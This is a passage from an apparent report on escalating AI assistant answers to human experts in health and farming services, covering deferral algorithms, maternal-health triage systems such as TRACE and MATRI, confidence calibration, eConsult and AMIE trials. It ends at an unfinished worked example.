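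n × kl(a, q) ≤ log T + log log T

Here T is the number of rounds the system will run for, roughly the number of questions it expects, and kl is a standard measure of how badly a true accuracy of q would explain an observed accuracy of a. For 100,000 questions, the formula gives these estimates:

| Answers reviewed | Answers right | Estimate used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 10 | 25% |
| 100 | 90 | 68% |
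| 1,000 | 900 | 84% |

KL-PBD applies the queue rule as if these estimates were the true accuracies. It therefore escalates unfamiliar kinds of question readily when the queue is short and less readily when it is long. As reviews accumulate, the estimates rise towards the observed accuracy, and the assistant answers more questions alone.

The guarantees limit regret, the extra loss compared with a policy that knew the true accuracies from the start. If the accuracy at each confidence level is clearly above or below the relevant thresholds, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. Going from 10,000 questions to 100,000 adds about as much regret as going from 1,000 to 10,000. In the worst case, regret grows roughly with the square root, so 100 times as many questions bring about ten times as much regret. In both cases, regret per question shrinks towards zero. Saketos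 and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general.

The most relevant test used MedMCQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from medical examinations, and a small language model, Qwen3-4B. Agreement among the model's answers was a poor guide to accuracy. Even when all 20 answers agreed, they were right only 79% of the time. In simulations with 100,000 questions, the experts had a 35% chance of clearing a waiting question in each round, and the queue could hold eight questions.

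| Policy | Regret, in wrong answers |
|---|---|
| KL-PBD+, a less cautious variant | 40 |
| KL-PBD | 100 |
| Greedy, uses the average so far | 2,237 |
| Treats agreement as accuracy, but tracks the queue | 2,579 |
| Fixed confidence threshold | 5,307 |
| Learns accuracy, but ignores the queue | 7,611 |

Although the policy in the last row also learns cautiously from expert feedback, it did worse than a fixed threshold because it kept filling the queue. In a separate run with slower experts, the queue was full in 41 to 56% of rounds under policies that ignored it.

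KL-PBD needs time to learn, but it can be worth using within a few months at a small service. In MedMCQA runs of 10,000 questions, or 50 days at 200 a day, its regret was 52, against 258 for the policy that treated agreement as accuracy. It is less useful when the confidence scores are already nearly calibrated, as the smallest model's were on competition mathematics. There, the same simple policy had a regret of 102, against 299 for KL-PBD and 115 for the variant. A service should therefore check calibration on a sample before it builds a system to learn it.

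KL-PBD also assumes that experts are always right and that all errors are equally serious, so by itself it would not put the poisoning questions first. A service would need to set a separate error penalty for each category. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) estimates how effective both the chatbot and the human staff are while the service runs, instead of assuming that expert quality is known.

Reviews are even more valuable if the AI uses them to improve its answers. Lykouris and Weng show that a policy that considers only the current case then sends too few of the most informative cases to reviewers. Their algorithm reserves one place in the queue for a case the AI would learn from, and reviewers take that case first. Allowing only one such case at a time limits the delay to other cases. Random audits of answers that were not escalated would also provide feedback that the service otherwise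 never gets.

### Account for tired experts

An expert's twentieth review of the day may be less accurate than the fifth. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when a typical workload is 50. Their method, FALCON, bases each decision on the case and the number of cases the expert has already handled in the session. They assume that the expert's accuracy improves during a short warm-up, peaks, then declines towards a minimum. Penalties during training keep the expert's total workload between a lower and an upper limit.

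Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on four image datasets, using simulated experts. They averaged accuracy over every possible division of work between the AI and the expert. FALCON scored 74.0% on a set of everyday objects, compared with 71.0% for the best earlier method, and led by 0.9 to 1.5 points on the other three datasets. In a harder test, where the experts' accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 steps, FALCON led by about four points without being retrained for that pattern.

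The team also used a fatigue curve from real mammogram readers, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON still performed best, but the test used colon tissue slides and simulated experts. The method treats every case as equally tiring and allows no recovery during a session, which seems especially unrealistic for a counsellor whose calls range from a wrong number to a suicide attempt.

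Mou and colleagues' method tracks the expert's recent record. It assumes no particular curve and also learns the usual pattern of change during training. In tests on simulated experts based on three real people whose accuracy changed while they labelled images, it improved accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points over a method that ignored time. When the researchers replayed the same people's actual answers, the gains were 0.8 to 3.8 points, though the smallest was too uncertain to count. On chest X-rays, with the simulated radiologist's fatigue deliberately exaggerated, AUROC (a measure of diagnostic accuracy on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.79 to 0.84.

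Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern over a session. Removing all feedback about the expert's recent answers reduced performance by at most 0.36 points in the image-labelling test. A small service could therefore get much of the gain by measuring how its reviewers' accuracy changes over a shift and planning around it. Live feedback matters more on an unusual day, but if the system stops sending cases to a tired expert, it gets no feedback to show when the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues also warn that managers could use these records to monitor individual workers, and recommend using the records only for escalation decisions.

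Fatigue affects the order in which experts should review cases, as well as how many they should review. As an invented example, suppose a fresh expert is right on 99.5% of the poisoning questions, a tired expert on 97%, and the assistant on 98%. Reviewing a poisoning question early in the shift avoids an expected loss of 15, but reviewing it late adds an expected loss of 10, because the tired expert is less accurate than the assistant. The poisoning questions should therefore go first in the day as well as first in the ranking. Questions from the 60% group are still worth sending in the afternoon, since even an expert who is right 75% of the time improves on the assistant.

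### What the queue models leave out

Saketos and colleagues count every escalated question as correctly answered, however long the answer takes, but real users give up. If a tenth of those still waiting leave each day, about 27% have gone after three days, and a review that would have avoided a loss of 8 avoids an average of only 5.8. The farmer with blight will probably have sprayed something by then. Lykouris and Weng's model comes closer to capturing the effect of delay, because a post does harm only for a limited time and a late review prevents less of it. A service could account for delay by giving each case a deadline, such as the next spraying day, and not escalating cases that no expert can reach in time.

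Cases can also get worse in the queue. With a constant holding cost, the fifth day of waiting counts the same as the first, but blight spreads faster as more plants catch it. In a conversation, the wait can also make the expert's job harder. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, report a randomised experiment at the Chinese shopping site Taobao with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Some workers supervised an AI agent and took over when it failed. When software passed them a chat because the AI couldn't handle the problem, their help preserved the quality of service. It was less effective when the customer was already frustrated, partly because the workers made less effort, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. Stepping in earlier helped. Crisis calls are very different from shopping complaints, but a helpline could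 easily have the same problem if callers grow more distressed before a counsellor joins.

The models also don't account for fairness to people whose cases never rank high. In the 200-question example, nobody in the 90% group ever gets a review, although five of them receive a wrong answer every day. This is much harder to defend if the same people are always in the group than if it changes from day to day. Growers of a minor crop, for example, might always be in it because their losses look small in the operator's figures.

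Selective feedback makes this unfairness worse. Suppose the assistant often misunderstands one dialect, but its confidence estimates are just as high for those speakers. Their questions rank low, so experts rarely see them and the estimates are never corrected. The ranking can then be both unfair and inefficient, even if it looks efficient in the service's own data.

Reserving some reviews for randomly chosen questions would help with both problems. If four of the 20 daily reviews went to random questions from the 90% group, the total cost would rise from 248 to 272, or about 10%. Each question in that group would have an 8% chance of a review, and the service would get regular feedback on answers it now leaves unchecked. If the estimates of need are accurate, each random review takes a place from a user with a greater expected need, but the service can't know whether they are accurate without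 such reviews. It should also compare error rates by language, region and sex, and use more of the reserved reviews for any group with few checked answers.

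## Detect the cases that need an expert

To rank cases by expected loss, a service has to estimate how much harm a wrong answer would do and how likely the assistant is to be wrong, and each estimate needs different signals. The service can't judge urgency from the assistant's confidence, because the assistant may interpret heavy bleeding in pregnancy with very high confidence and still have to send the woman to hospital.

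| Signal | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Danger-sign rules | Emergencies described in expected words | Unlisted symptoms and unusual wording |
| Similarity to known symptoms | Indirect descriptions of listed symptoms | Symptoms with no similar entry |
| No evidence in the knowledge base | Questions outside the approved documents | Wrong answers based on a related passage |
| The model's stated confidence | Some difficult questions | Confident mistakes |
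| Agreement among repeated answers | Unstable answers | Mistakes that the model repeats every time |
| The user's request for a person | Distrust, distress and repeated misunderstanding | Users who don't know they are in danger |

### Write rules for danger signs

The simplest approach is to give a language model a list of danger signs and ask whether a message describes an emergency. Noora Health, a non-profit whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month from Indian families on WhatsApp, started this way. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the system on 427 real messages, including 147 emergencies. The system flagged 56.5% of the emergencies (its recall) and missed the other 64. Of the messages it flagged, 65.4% were real emergencies (its precision).

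The list left out most of what the clinicians knew. They followed an unwritten decision tree in which urgency often depends on a combination of facts, and they turned it into 231 rules. Of these, 141 stand alone, such as treating any seizure as an emergency. The other 90 require a second symptom or a fact about the patient. For example, abdominal pain counts as an emergency when it occurs with vaginal bleeding, but not on its own. Giving the same language model these rules instead of the list raised recall to 83.7% but lowered precision to 58.6%.

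Noora Health's current system, TRACE, separates reading the message from making the decision. A language model matches the message to a vocabulary of 184 symptoms, which covers 745 ways patients describe them, and ordinary software then applies rules to make the decision. Recall was 81.0% and precision 62.0%, too close to the previous version's results to tell which is more accurate. The advantage of TRACE is that staff can find the cause of each mistake. It missed a pregnant woman with a blood pressure of 167 because the rule covered only women already registered as high-risk. It missed another woman because the vocabulary had no entry for an overdue pregnancy. Clinicians can fix both problems without changing the language model, and they added 48 rules in the first few months of use.

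Since June 2026, TRACE has sorted 152,421 messages and flagged 18.7% of them. Nurses marked 17.8% of the flags as unnecessary, compared with 38% in the test. The drop may not be a real improvement, since busy nurses may leave some false alarms uncorrected. Nurses also answer the messages that TRACE does not flag, so they can catch an emergency it missed, but an assistant that replies to users directly lacks this protection.

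### A full example: MATRI

Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *MATRI*, describe an assistant that does reply directly. It answers questions about pregnancy and newborn care in India, and sorts messages into three groups: emergency now, needs care the same day, and safe to answer. The first published version works as follows:

1. The software looks for the user's stage: pregnant, recently given birth, or caring for a newborn. It uses data from the host platform if available, such as the week of pregnancy, and otherwise searches for phrases such as "weeks pregnant" or "since delivery". If it finds nothing, it assumes that the user is pregnant.
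2. Fixed text patterns search for explicit emergencies. Six groups count as emergencies now: suicidal statements, domestic violence, heavy bleeding, seizures, chest pain or breathlessness, and warning signs of high blood pressure. Four need care the same day, including an infected wound and a baby that is moving less.
3. If no pattern matches, a small model compares the meaning of the message with 22 descriptions of emergency symptoms. A similarity score of at least 0.50 means an emergency now, and a score from 0.30 up to 0.50 means the same day.
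4. For an emergency, the software sends a template written by experts. There are separate templates for a mental health crisis, domestic violence and a medical emergency. The medical one tells the user to seek emergency care immediately and gives no other advice.
5. If the message passes these checks, the system retrieves passages from medical guidelines, and a large language model drafts an answer from them. The model must write an urgency label on the first line. If the label is urgent, the software discards the draft and sends a template.

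In the last step, a much more capable model, which is also given the guidelines, can escalate cases that the earlier steps did not. The earlier steps use no large language model, so they are fast and their mistakes are easier to predict.

Some of those mistakes are visible in the design. The software ignores a match if a word such as "no" or "not" appears in the 50 characters before it, so that "no bleeding" doesn't count as bleeding. But "I have not slept, heavy bleeding since morning" would also fail to trigger the bleeding pattern, and only the later steps could catch it. If a parent writes only "fever since last night" about a newborn and the platform has no birth date, the software treats the message as if the mother were pregnant and had the fever herself.

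The templates are also referrals rather than handoffs, since nobody receives the case.

### Adjust urgency to the stage

Stage matters because the same symptom can be harmless at one point and dangerous at another. These examples come from the two systems' rules:

| Symptom | Stage and other facts | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Baby moving less | First three months of pregnancy | Not an emergency (TRACE) |
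| Baby moving less | Later in pregnancy | Emergency (TRACE) |
| Baby moving less | Pregnant | Care the same day (MATRI) |
| Fever | Newborn who is not feeding | Emergency now (MATRI) |
| Fever with a red, painful breast | After the birth | Care the same day (MATRI) |
| Leg pain | Pregnant, with swelling and redness | Emergency (TRACE) |
| Leg swelling | After the birth, with chest pain or trouble breathing | Emergency (TRACE) |

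A woman usually cannot feel the baby move in the first three months, so a lack of movement then is no cause for alarm. Later it can mean the baby is in danger. The two systems treat that later case differently, perhaps because TRACE has no "same day" category. A service that borrows rules from another should therefore have local clinicians check what action each category requires, and how soon.

Stored information can also be wrong or out of date. If a woman's profile still lists her as pregnant a week after the birth, the assistant will apply the wrong rules to her bleeding and her baby's fever. It would be sensible for the assistant to confirm whether she is still pregnant once her due date has passed.

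### What MATRI's tests found

Jha and colleagues tested MATRI's triage on 150 patient profiles and questions, which experts had labelled by urgency. The revised abstract reports 88.5% recall and 90.9% precision across three language-specific test sets. MATRI therefore missed about one emergency in nine, and about one in eleven of its alarms was false.

The first version had a slightly lower recall of 86.7%. It caught 43 of the 45 emergencies that needed immediate care, but only 35 of the 45 that needed care the same day. Missing mostly less urgent cases is better than missing haemorrhages, but an unnoticed wound infection may become an emergency a week later.

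Precision will be lower in real use than in that test, because emergencies made up 90 of the test's 150 questions and are much rarer in ordinary messages. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are emergencies. At the first version's error rates, MATRI would flag 43 of them and about 142 of the other 950, so roughly three in four flagged messages would not be emergencies.

MATRI raised far fewer alarms on 781 real messages. It sent four emergency templates, and experts judged all four correct. It also refused 13 messages as outside its scope, including one vague description of pain that may have been a crisis. The experts saw only the 17 messages that triggered a template, so they could not find emergencies among the other 764. A separate expert review of 59 ordinary answers found no serious safety problems, but with so few answers the true rate of such problems could still be as high as 6%. MATRI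 flagged about 0.5% of real messages, while TRACE flagged 18.7%. Their users and definitions of an emergency differ, but the gap is large enough that clinicians should check a random sample of the messages MATRI did not flag.

A randomised pilot is under way on WhatsApp. Over 14 days, users assigned to MATRI sent 1.57 times as many substantive messages as users assigned to an older kind of chatbot, which matches each message to a set of known intents. The MATRI users also included details about themselves more often, which gives the triage more information. The abstract gives no figures from the pilot on missed emergencies or users' health.

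### Check whether the documents contain an answer

An assistant that answers from approved documents can escalate a question when it finds nothing relevant, as ASHABot does. This works well for a question about a crop or medicine that the documents never mention. It fails when the search finds a passage that is on topic but doesn't answer the question, because the model can use that passage to produce a plausible answer instead of escalating.

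Jha and colleagues tested the search on 100 artificial questions, each of which needed several passages from the guidelines. The 50 best search results included at least one passage that helped answer the question 93% of the time. When the results were reranked with the method MATRI uses, the top five included such a passage only 74% of the time. MATRI passes seven passages to the language model, so for some questions the useful evidence is in the library but never reaches the model. If the assistant escalates those questions, an expert spends time on questions the documents already answer. Improving the search may therefore free more expert time than changing the escalation threshold.

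### Don't rely on the model's stated confidence

The easiest way to estimate the chance that a model's answer is wrong is to ask the model how confident it is. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) did this with five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5 got 82 to 84% of them right and stated a confidence slightly below that, so it was fairly well calibrated. The other models, which were older or smaller, were not. Another test replaced the correct option with "insufficient information", and some models kept choosing wrong options with high confidence.

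The same problem occurs with medical images. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), which studies questions about brain scans, cites tests in which models' average stated confidence on wrong answers was between 82% and 97%. A service that consulted an expert only when stated confidence was below 95% would have sent many of those answers straight to the user.

Newer models know more, but many still guess when they don't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on many topics and measures how often they guess instead of admitting that they do not know:

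| Model | Guessing rate | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | October 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | October 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% | October 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | November 2026 |

The first four figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the last two from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra is also among the most knowledgeable models on this test, so a model can be knowledgeable and still be bad at flagging questions it can't answer.

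Suppose a service escalates a question only when the model declines to answer it. At a guessing rate of 59%, most of the questions that the model can't answer would get a wrong answer and never reach an expert. At 4%, almost all of them would be escalated, but this takes a lot of expert time. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly, and declined the other 37% or so. A service that received 200 equally hard questions a day would have to escalate about 75. The real number should be lower, because most users ask easier questions.

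The guessing rate measures only whether a model answers, so a model that often guesses may still give its guesses low confidence scores. A service should test whether it does on the service's own questions before using the score, and test again whenever the supplier changes the model. The figures above vary so much that a threshold tuned for one model could be badly wrong for another.

### Compare repeated answers and their reasons

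Comparing repeated answers can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) used small open models to generate eight answers to each of a set of medical exam questions. With their main model, all eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and 100 of those answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a much harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. High agreement can therefore be much weaker evidence of a correct answer when the questions are hard.

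The researchers then tried two more checks on the unanimous answers. First, they compared the reasons given for each answer, since eight different justifications for the same conclusion suggest that the model is making them up. Second, they searched for evidence against the answer and asked the model to reconsider. It changed 14 to 27% of its wrong unanimous answers, but only 3 to 6% of its correct ones.

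With both checks, the system could answer about 55% of the unanimous questions with an error rate of 9%. If those rates held for all 746, the system would give about 37 wrong answers instead of 100, but it would send about 334 questions to an expert. That is roughly five reviews for each error avoided, which is a good use of experts' time for questions about pesticide doses but not for questions about row spacing.

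A second model does not solve the problem either. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), pairs of models gave the same answer to clinical questions 81% of the time on average, but their explanations shared very few medical concepts. Stated reasoning also tended to be less faithful when a model repeated its answer more consistently.

### Take requests for a person seriously

Some users ask for a human because the assistant has misunderstood them three times, or because they want to tell a person something they don't want to tell a machine. The request itself is the only reliable sign of either reason. The assistant should check the message for signs of danger, record the request and say when a person could reply. It should not try to dissuade the user.

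When experts are scarce, a user's request for one should put the case in the queue, but the expected loss should determine its position. If requests went straight to the front, users would learn to start by asking for a person, and less assertive users would wait longer. A service also can't rely on users to escalate themselves, because some won't recognize the danger. A first-time parent, for example, may not know that a newborn's fever is dangerous.

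### Ask a question or escalate now

MATRI's two serious factual mistakes in the review of 59 answers both involved missing information. In one case, it reassured a user about a specific point in pregnancy without first asking how far along she was, which would have prevented the mistake. Noora Health's nurses are trained to ask for missing details, but TRACE does not ask for them.

A question is worth asking when the answer would change the decision and waiting for it is safe. Combination rules show exactly what to ask. In TRACE, burning urination during pregnancy is an emergency only if the woman also has a fever. If she mentions the burning but not whether she has a fever, the assistant should ask.

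Suppose 100 women report this symptom without mentioning fever, and 20 of them have one. Sending all of them to a nurse takes 100 reviews, while sending none misses 20 women who need care. If the assistant asks about fever and 90 reply, about 18 will report one. The nurse then reviews those 18 and the ten who didn't reply, for a total of 28 cases. These numbers are invented, but asking saves many reviews whenever most answers are reassuring. The assistant needs a time limit for replies, after which it treats silence as a report of fever. Otherwise, a woman who is too ill to reply would never reach the nurse.

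If a standalone rule already applies, asking a question before giving the instruction only wastes time. A woman who writes that she is bleeding heavily needs to go to hospital whatever her week of pregnancy, so the assistant should tell her to go and then ask whether someone can take her. MATRI likewise responds to "I can't go on anymore" by sending crisis line numbers immediately. The words could mean ordinary exhaustion, but sending an unneeded phone number does little harm compared with missing a suicide risk.

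Hedging can cause as much delay as asking a question. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) describes a clinician's review of language models' triage advice. In one case, the model hedged where the clinician thought the patient needed a definite instruction to seek urgent care. In another, the model gave the officially correct answer, but the clinician thought it was too early to commit because the condition would take time to become clear. In a case like the second, the assistant could tell the user which changes to watch for and when to report back.

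The danger-sign rules should also run on every reply, because people often mention the most important symptom late, sometimes only after getting an answer about something else.

### Handle short, mixed-language and mistranscribed messages

All these signals depend on understanding the message, which may be five words long, mix two languages and contain no punctuation. Many Indian users also type their own language in the Latin alphabet. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) studied 3,153 real messages to a maternal health service and found that 83% of the Hindi ones were written this way. They asked language models to label each message as an emergency, not an emergency or too unclear to tell.

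The four best models flagged 67% of emergencies written in the original script and 65% of those in Latin letters. Latin letters had a larger effect on how often the models labelled messages unclear, which rose from 12% to 19% for emergencies and from 13% to 25% for harmless messages. A service that ignores unclear messages would therefore miss more emergencies, but escalating them all would fill the queue with routine questions.

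A better option is to process only the unclear messages a second time. Khullar and colleagues had the model rewrite those messages in the language's native script and then reconsider them. With GPT-4o, this raised the share of emergencies flagged among Latin-letter messages from 64% to 69%. Rewriting every message lowered that share to 52%, so cleaning up the text can remove the signs of an emergency. A service should check messages for danger signs before it rewrites or translates them.

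The right fix also depends on the language. In 73% of the tested model's errors on Latin-letter Hindi, it interpreted the message correctly but chose the wrong label. Written rules such as TRACE's may help with those errors. For Kannada, 81% of the errors came from misinterpreting the message, and rules can't help if the model never extracts the symptom. The service needs staff who can read any language the model can't yet interpret reliably.

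Transcription errors in voice messages caused many of the needless escalations in ASHABot's pilot, but they can also hide an emergency. If the software drops "not" from "the baby is not moving", the transcript describes a healthy baby. The assistant can reduce this risk by repeating the key fact back to the user and by attaching the original recording to any case it escalates to an expert.

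## Prepare the case for a doctor in telemedicine

After an assistant escalates a medical case, the time a doctor spends on it depends on when the doctor joins and how much of the work is already done. Telemedicine services mostly use live transfer, asynchronous review or written consultation between doctors.

Live transfer gives the patient an immediate answer, but a clinician has to be free and must use a whole consultation on the case. Services therefore try to keep routine questions out of it. Included Health's *A peer-reviewed blueprint for safe, AI-led clinical guidance* describes the American company's assistant, which sorts chats into standard, high-risk and emergency, and sends the riskier ones to staff. With sorting, 65% fewer standard questions went straight to staff. However, the assistant classified and routed only 80% of questions appropriately. Clinicians also read every clinical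 chat daily for seven weeks, which a service short of staff could not do.

In asynchronous review, an expert checks a prepared case later, sometimes within minutes. At the telehealth company Alan, a doctor must rate every reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes and can take over the conversation. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) argues that the supply of doctors limits designs like Alan's. If the reply can wait a few hours, a doctor can review a batch of cases between appointments.

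In a written consultation, or eConsult, a general doctor sends a specialist a question about a patient, and the specialist answers in writing without seeing the patient.

### What eConsult saves

eConsult has years of data from ordinary practice. Liddy, Guglani and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Differences in Utilization of the Ontario eConsult Service*, analysed the 72,948 cases that the Canadian province's service handled in 2021. The general doctor types a question, attaches photographs or test results and picks one of 137 specialties, and a case assigner finds a specialist who is available. The median reply arrived in one day and took 15 minutes of the specialist's time. If 15 minutes was also the average, the whole province's cases took about 18,000 hours, or the working year of roughly ten specialists.

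In the systematic review *Family Physician–to–Hospital Specialist Electronic Consultation and Access to Hospital Care*, median response times at other services ranged from one hour to 39 days, although specialists spent a median of only 5 to 15 minutes on each consultation. Getting an appointment usually takes much longer. Ali and colleagues (2025) cite a median wait of 78 days to see a specialist in Canada, and *From Pilot to Practice* reports an average wait of almost four months for a gastroenterology appointment at one Boston hospital.

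Estimates of how many visits eConsult avoids depend on how researchers count them. In Ontario, doctors reported considering a referral and then avoiding it in 48% of rural cases and 51% of urban ones. *Evaluation of an interdisciplinary electronic consultation service* (Peeters, Muris and colleagues, 2026) used hospital records instead. It followed 2,183 eConsults at a Dutch hospital, where the median reply took one working day. Each general practitioner had to state beforehand whether they would otherwise have referred the patient.

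| | Hospital saw the patient within six months | Hospital did not |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would have referred | 666 | 803 |
| Doctor would not have referred | 264 | 450 |

The 803 avoided referrals are 37% of all cases. But the hospital also saw 264 patients whose doctors had not planned to refer them, so the total fell from 1,469 planned referrals to 930 actual ones. Some of the 264 were probably patients whose doctors had underestimated the problem, and for them the extra visit is a benefit of the service. The weak point of this calculation is its reliance on doctors' stated plans, since a doctor who is unsure may say "yes" and then never refer.

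eConsult stretches the supply of specialists but still needs a general doctor to ask the question. Liddy and colleagues note that at least 376,000 rural Ontarians had no access to primary care in 2022, so they could not benefit. Where general doctors are scarcer still, the person asking could be a nurse or community health worker, as in ASHABot. An AI assistant could help by checking the question before it goes out. *Provision of Digital Primary Health Care Services* lists missing information among the recurring problems with eConsult, and the Dutch service has no way for either doctor to ask a follow-up question.

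### Guardrailed AMIE: the AI takes the history and a doctor decides

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's conversational AI for diagnosis. Vedadi and colleagues adapted it for asynchronous review and called the result guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE. It works in four steps:

1. **Taking the history.** One AI agent asks about symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history. It forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks further questions to tell them apart. It then summarises the case so the patient can correct it, and explains that a doctor will review it.
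2. **Withholding advice.** A second agent checks each message before the patient sees it. If the message contains a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient, the agent rewrites it, up to three times.
3. **Writing up the case.** A third agent writes a SOAP note, a standard medical format with four parts: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and test results), assessment (the likely diagnoses) and plan (tests, treatment and follow-up). It also drafts a reply to the patient.
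4. **Review.** A doctor sees the conversation, the note and the draft side by side. The doctor can edit the note and the draft, then either sends the reply or asks for a follow-up consultation with the patient. The doctor remains responsible for the decision.

The definition of advice in the second step includes referrals. A service that copied it literally might stop the assistant from telling a patient with heavy bleeding to go to hospital, so it would need an exception for danger signs.

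Vedadi and colleagues tested the system in a simulated trial with 60 scenarios. Actors playing patients went through each scenario three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, who often work under a doctor's supervision. The human groups followed the same rules as g-AMIE, withholding advice and writing a note and a draft. More experienced doctors then reviewed the cases without knowing who had prepared them, and independent doctors rated the results.

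| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| First diagnosis was correct | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Reviewer sent the draft, edited or not | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68% | 43% | 35% |

g-AMIE also asked about 64% of the warning signs on each scenario's list, compared with 40% and 52% for the human groups. A good doctor would not ask about every sign on such a list, but a service could add fixed danger-sign questions so that the most serious ones never depend on the AI's judgement.

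Independent doctors approved of the reviewer's final decision in only half of the g-AMIE cases, although this was better than the 40% and 28% in the human groups. They thought the reviewer had not edited the reply appropriately in 43% of g-AMIE cases and had too little information to send one in 7%.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation. This figure is only a rough guide because it compares the trial with an earlier AMIE study, and typed consultations may well be slower than spoken ones. Reviewers also asked for a follow-up in four of the 60 cases. If each follow-up takes as long as a full consultation, the saving falls to about a third, and a doctor could handle about 50% more cases in the same hours.

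In the 200-question example, an increase of that size from better preparation would let the experts review 30 questions a day instead of 20. They could then cover the whole 60% group, and the total daily loss would fall from 248 to 168. g-AMIE sends every case to a doctor. A service with too few doctors to do that would need both a threshold to limit the number of cases they review and good preparation to shorten each review.

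The trial favoured the AI in some ways. The human groups had no training in the unusual task of taking a history without giving advice, and medical schools often teach doctors to link the two. The reviewers had no training in the method either, and several wanted more ways to contact the patient directly. The scenarios had known answers, and the actors could only simulate how a worried patient behaves. Vedadi and colleagues therefore warn against reading the results as a comparison of AI with clinicians in normal practice.

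### AMIE with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. One hundred adults chatted with AMIE about their problem up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients about possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. The doctor received the conversation and a summary before the appointment.

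A different doctor watched every chat live through a shared screen. These supervisors had orders to stop a chat if the patient was in danger, became very distressed or asked to stop, or if they saw a risk of clinical harm. They never had to, although with 100 chats the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as 3%. They spoke to the patient in three cases. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was in the future. Without live supervisors, a service would need some other way to rule out emergencies and explain when to seek emergency care.

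The clinic had already excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health problems, and patients had to use a computer rather than a phone. These limits leave out many of the people who most need an AI adviser. The screening also missed two patients, who had to leave the study when the chat revealed that their real concern was pregnancy or mental health rather than the complaint in their record.

Of the 100 patients, 98 attended their appointments. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final one in 88 cases, and its first choice was right in 55. Independent doctors found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinic's doctors in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their plans, but rated the clinic doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The comparison is uneven because the clinic's doctors could examine the patient, read the medical record and use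 AMIE's summary. Still, practicality matters a great deal in a poor district, where a plan that starts with a scan may be useless.

Doctors read AMIE's material and returned a survey in 44 cases, and they found the material helpful in 33 of them. The study cannot show that AMIE saves work, because each chat took up a supervisor's time on top of the normal appointment.

### Put the reason for escalation first

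Hospitals have studied written and spoken handoffs for decades, mostly those between doctors changing shifts. SBAR, the simpler of the two best-known formats, stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. I-PASS stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness (including what to do if things change) and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back.

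I-PASS has the better evidence. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) examined 10,740 admissions before and after nine children's hospital units introduced it. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions and preventable harm from 4.7 cases to 3.3, though medication errors did not change. Spoken handoffs took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after. The study had no control group, and the programme also included workshops, role-play and observation by senior staff, so the format alone may do less.

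AONL's *Hand-off tool reduces adverse events, study finds* (2022) summarises a later study of I-PASS in 32 hospitals, in which reports of harm related to handoffs fell by 47%. A review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) concludes that I-PASS probably improves patients' outcomes and that SBAR may do so. Most of the evidence comes from teaching hospitals, and it applies less directly to handoffs from software to a doctor. However, AHRQ's *Tool: I-PASS* suggests that standard scripts may matter particularly in virtual care, where team members never meet.

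Both formats start with what the receiver needs to know first. Without a structured format, trainee doctors spend too long on the background and delay the reason for the call, according to a study of 52 recorded handoffs cited in *Optimising paediatric afferent component early warning systems*. A SOAP note used as an escalation message has a similar weakness, because the assessment and plan come last. The assistant should put the reason for escalation above the note.

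People may leave information out of a handoff even when they have a format to follow. *Evaluation of a Novel Handoff Communication Strategy* examined 220 handoffs from emergency doctors to hospital doctors, 110 before an extended form of SBAR was introduced and 110 after. The doctors stated how ill the patient was in only 8 of the handoffs before the change and 16 of those after, a difference that could be due to chance. Software can complete every field every time, but it may invent something to fill a gap, so the form should accept "unknown" as an answer.

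### A worked example

Suppose a pregnant woman with epilepsy sends a voice message in the afternoon. She has read that her medicine, valproate, can harm the baby, and she wants to stop taking it tonight. The assistant could send this message to a doctor:

| Part | Message |
|---|---|
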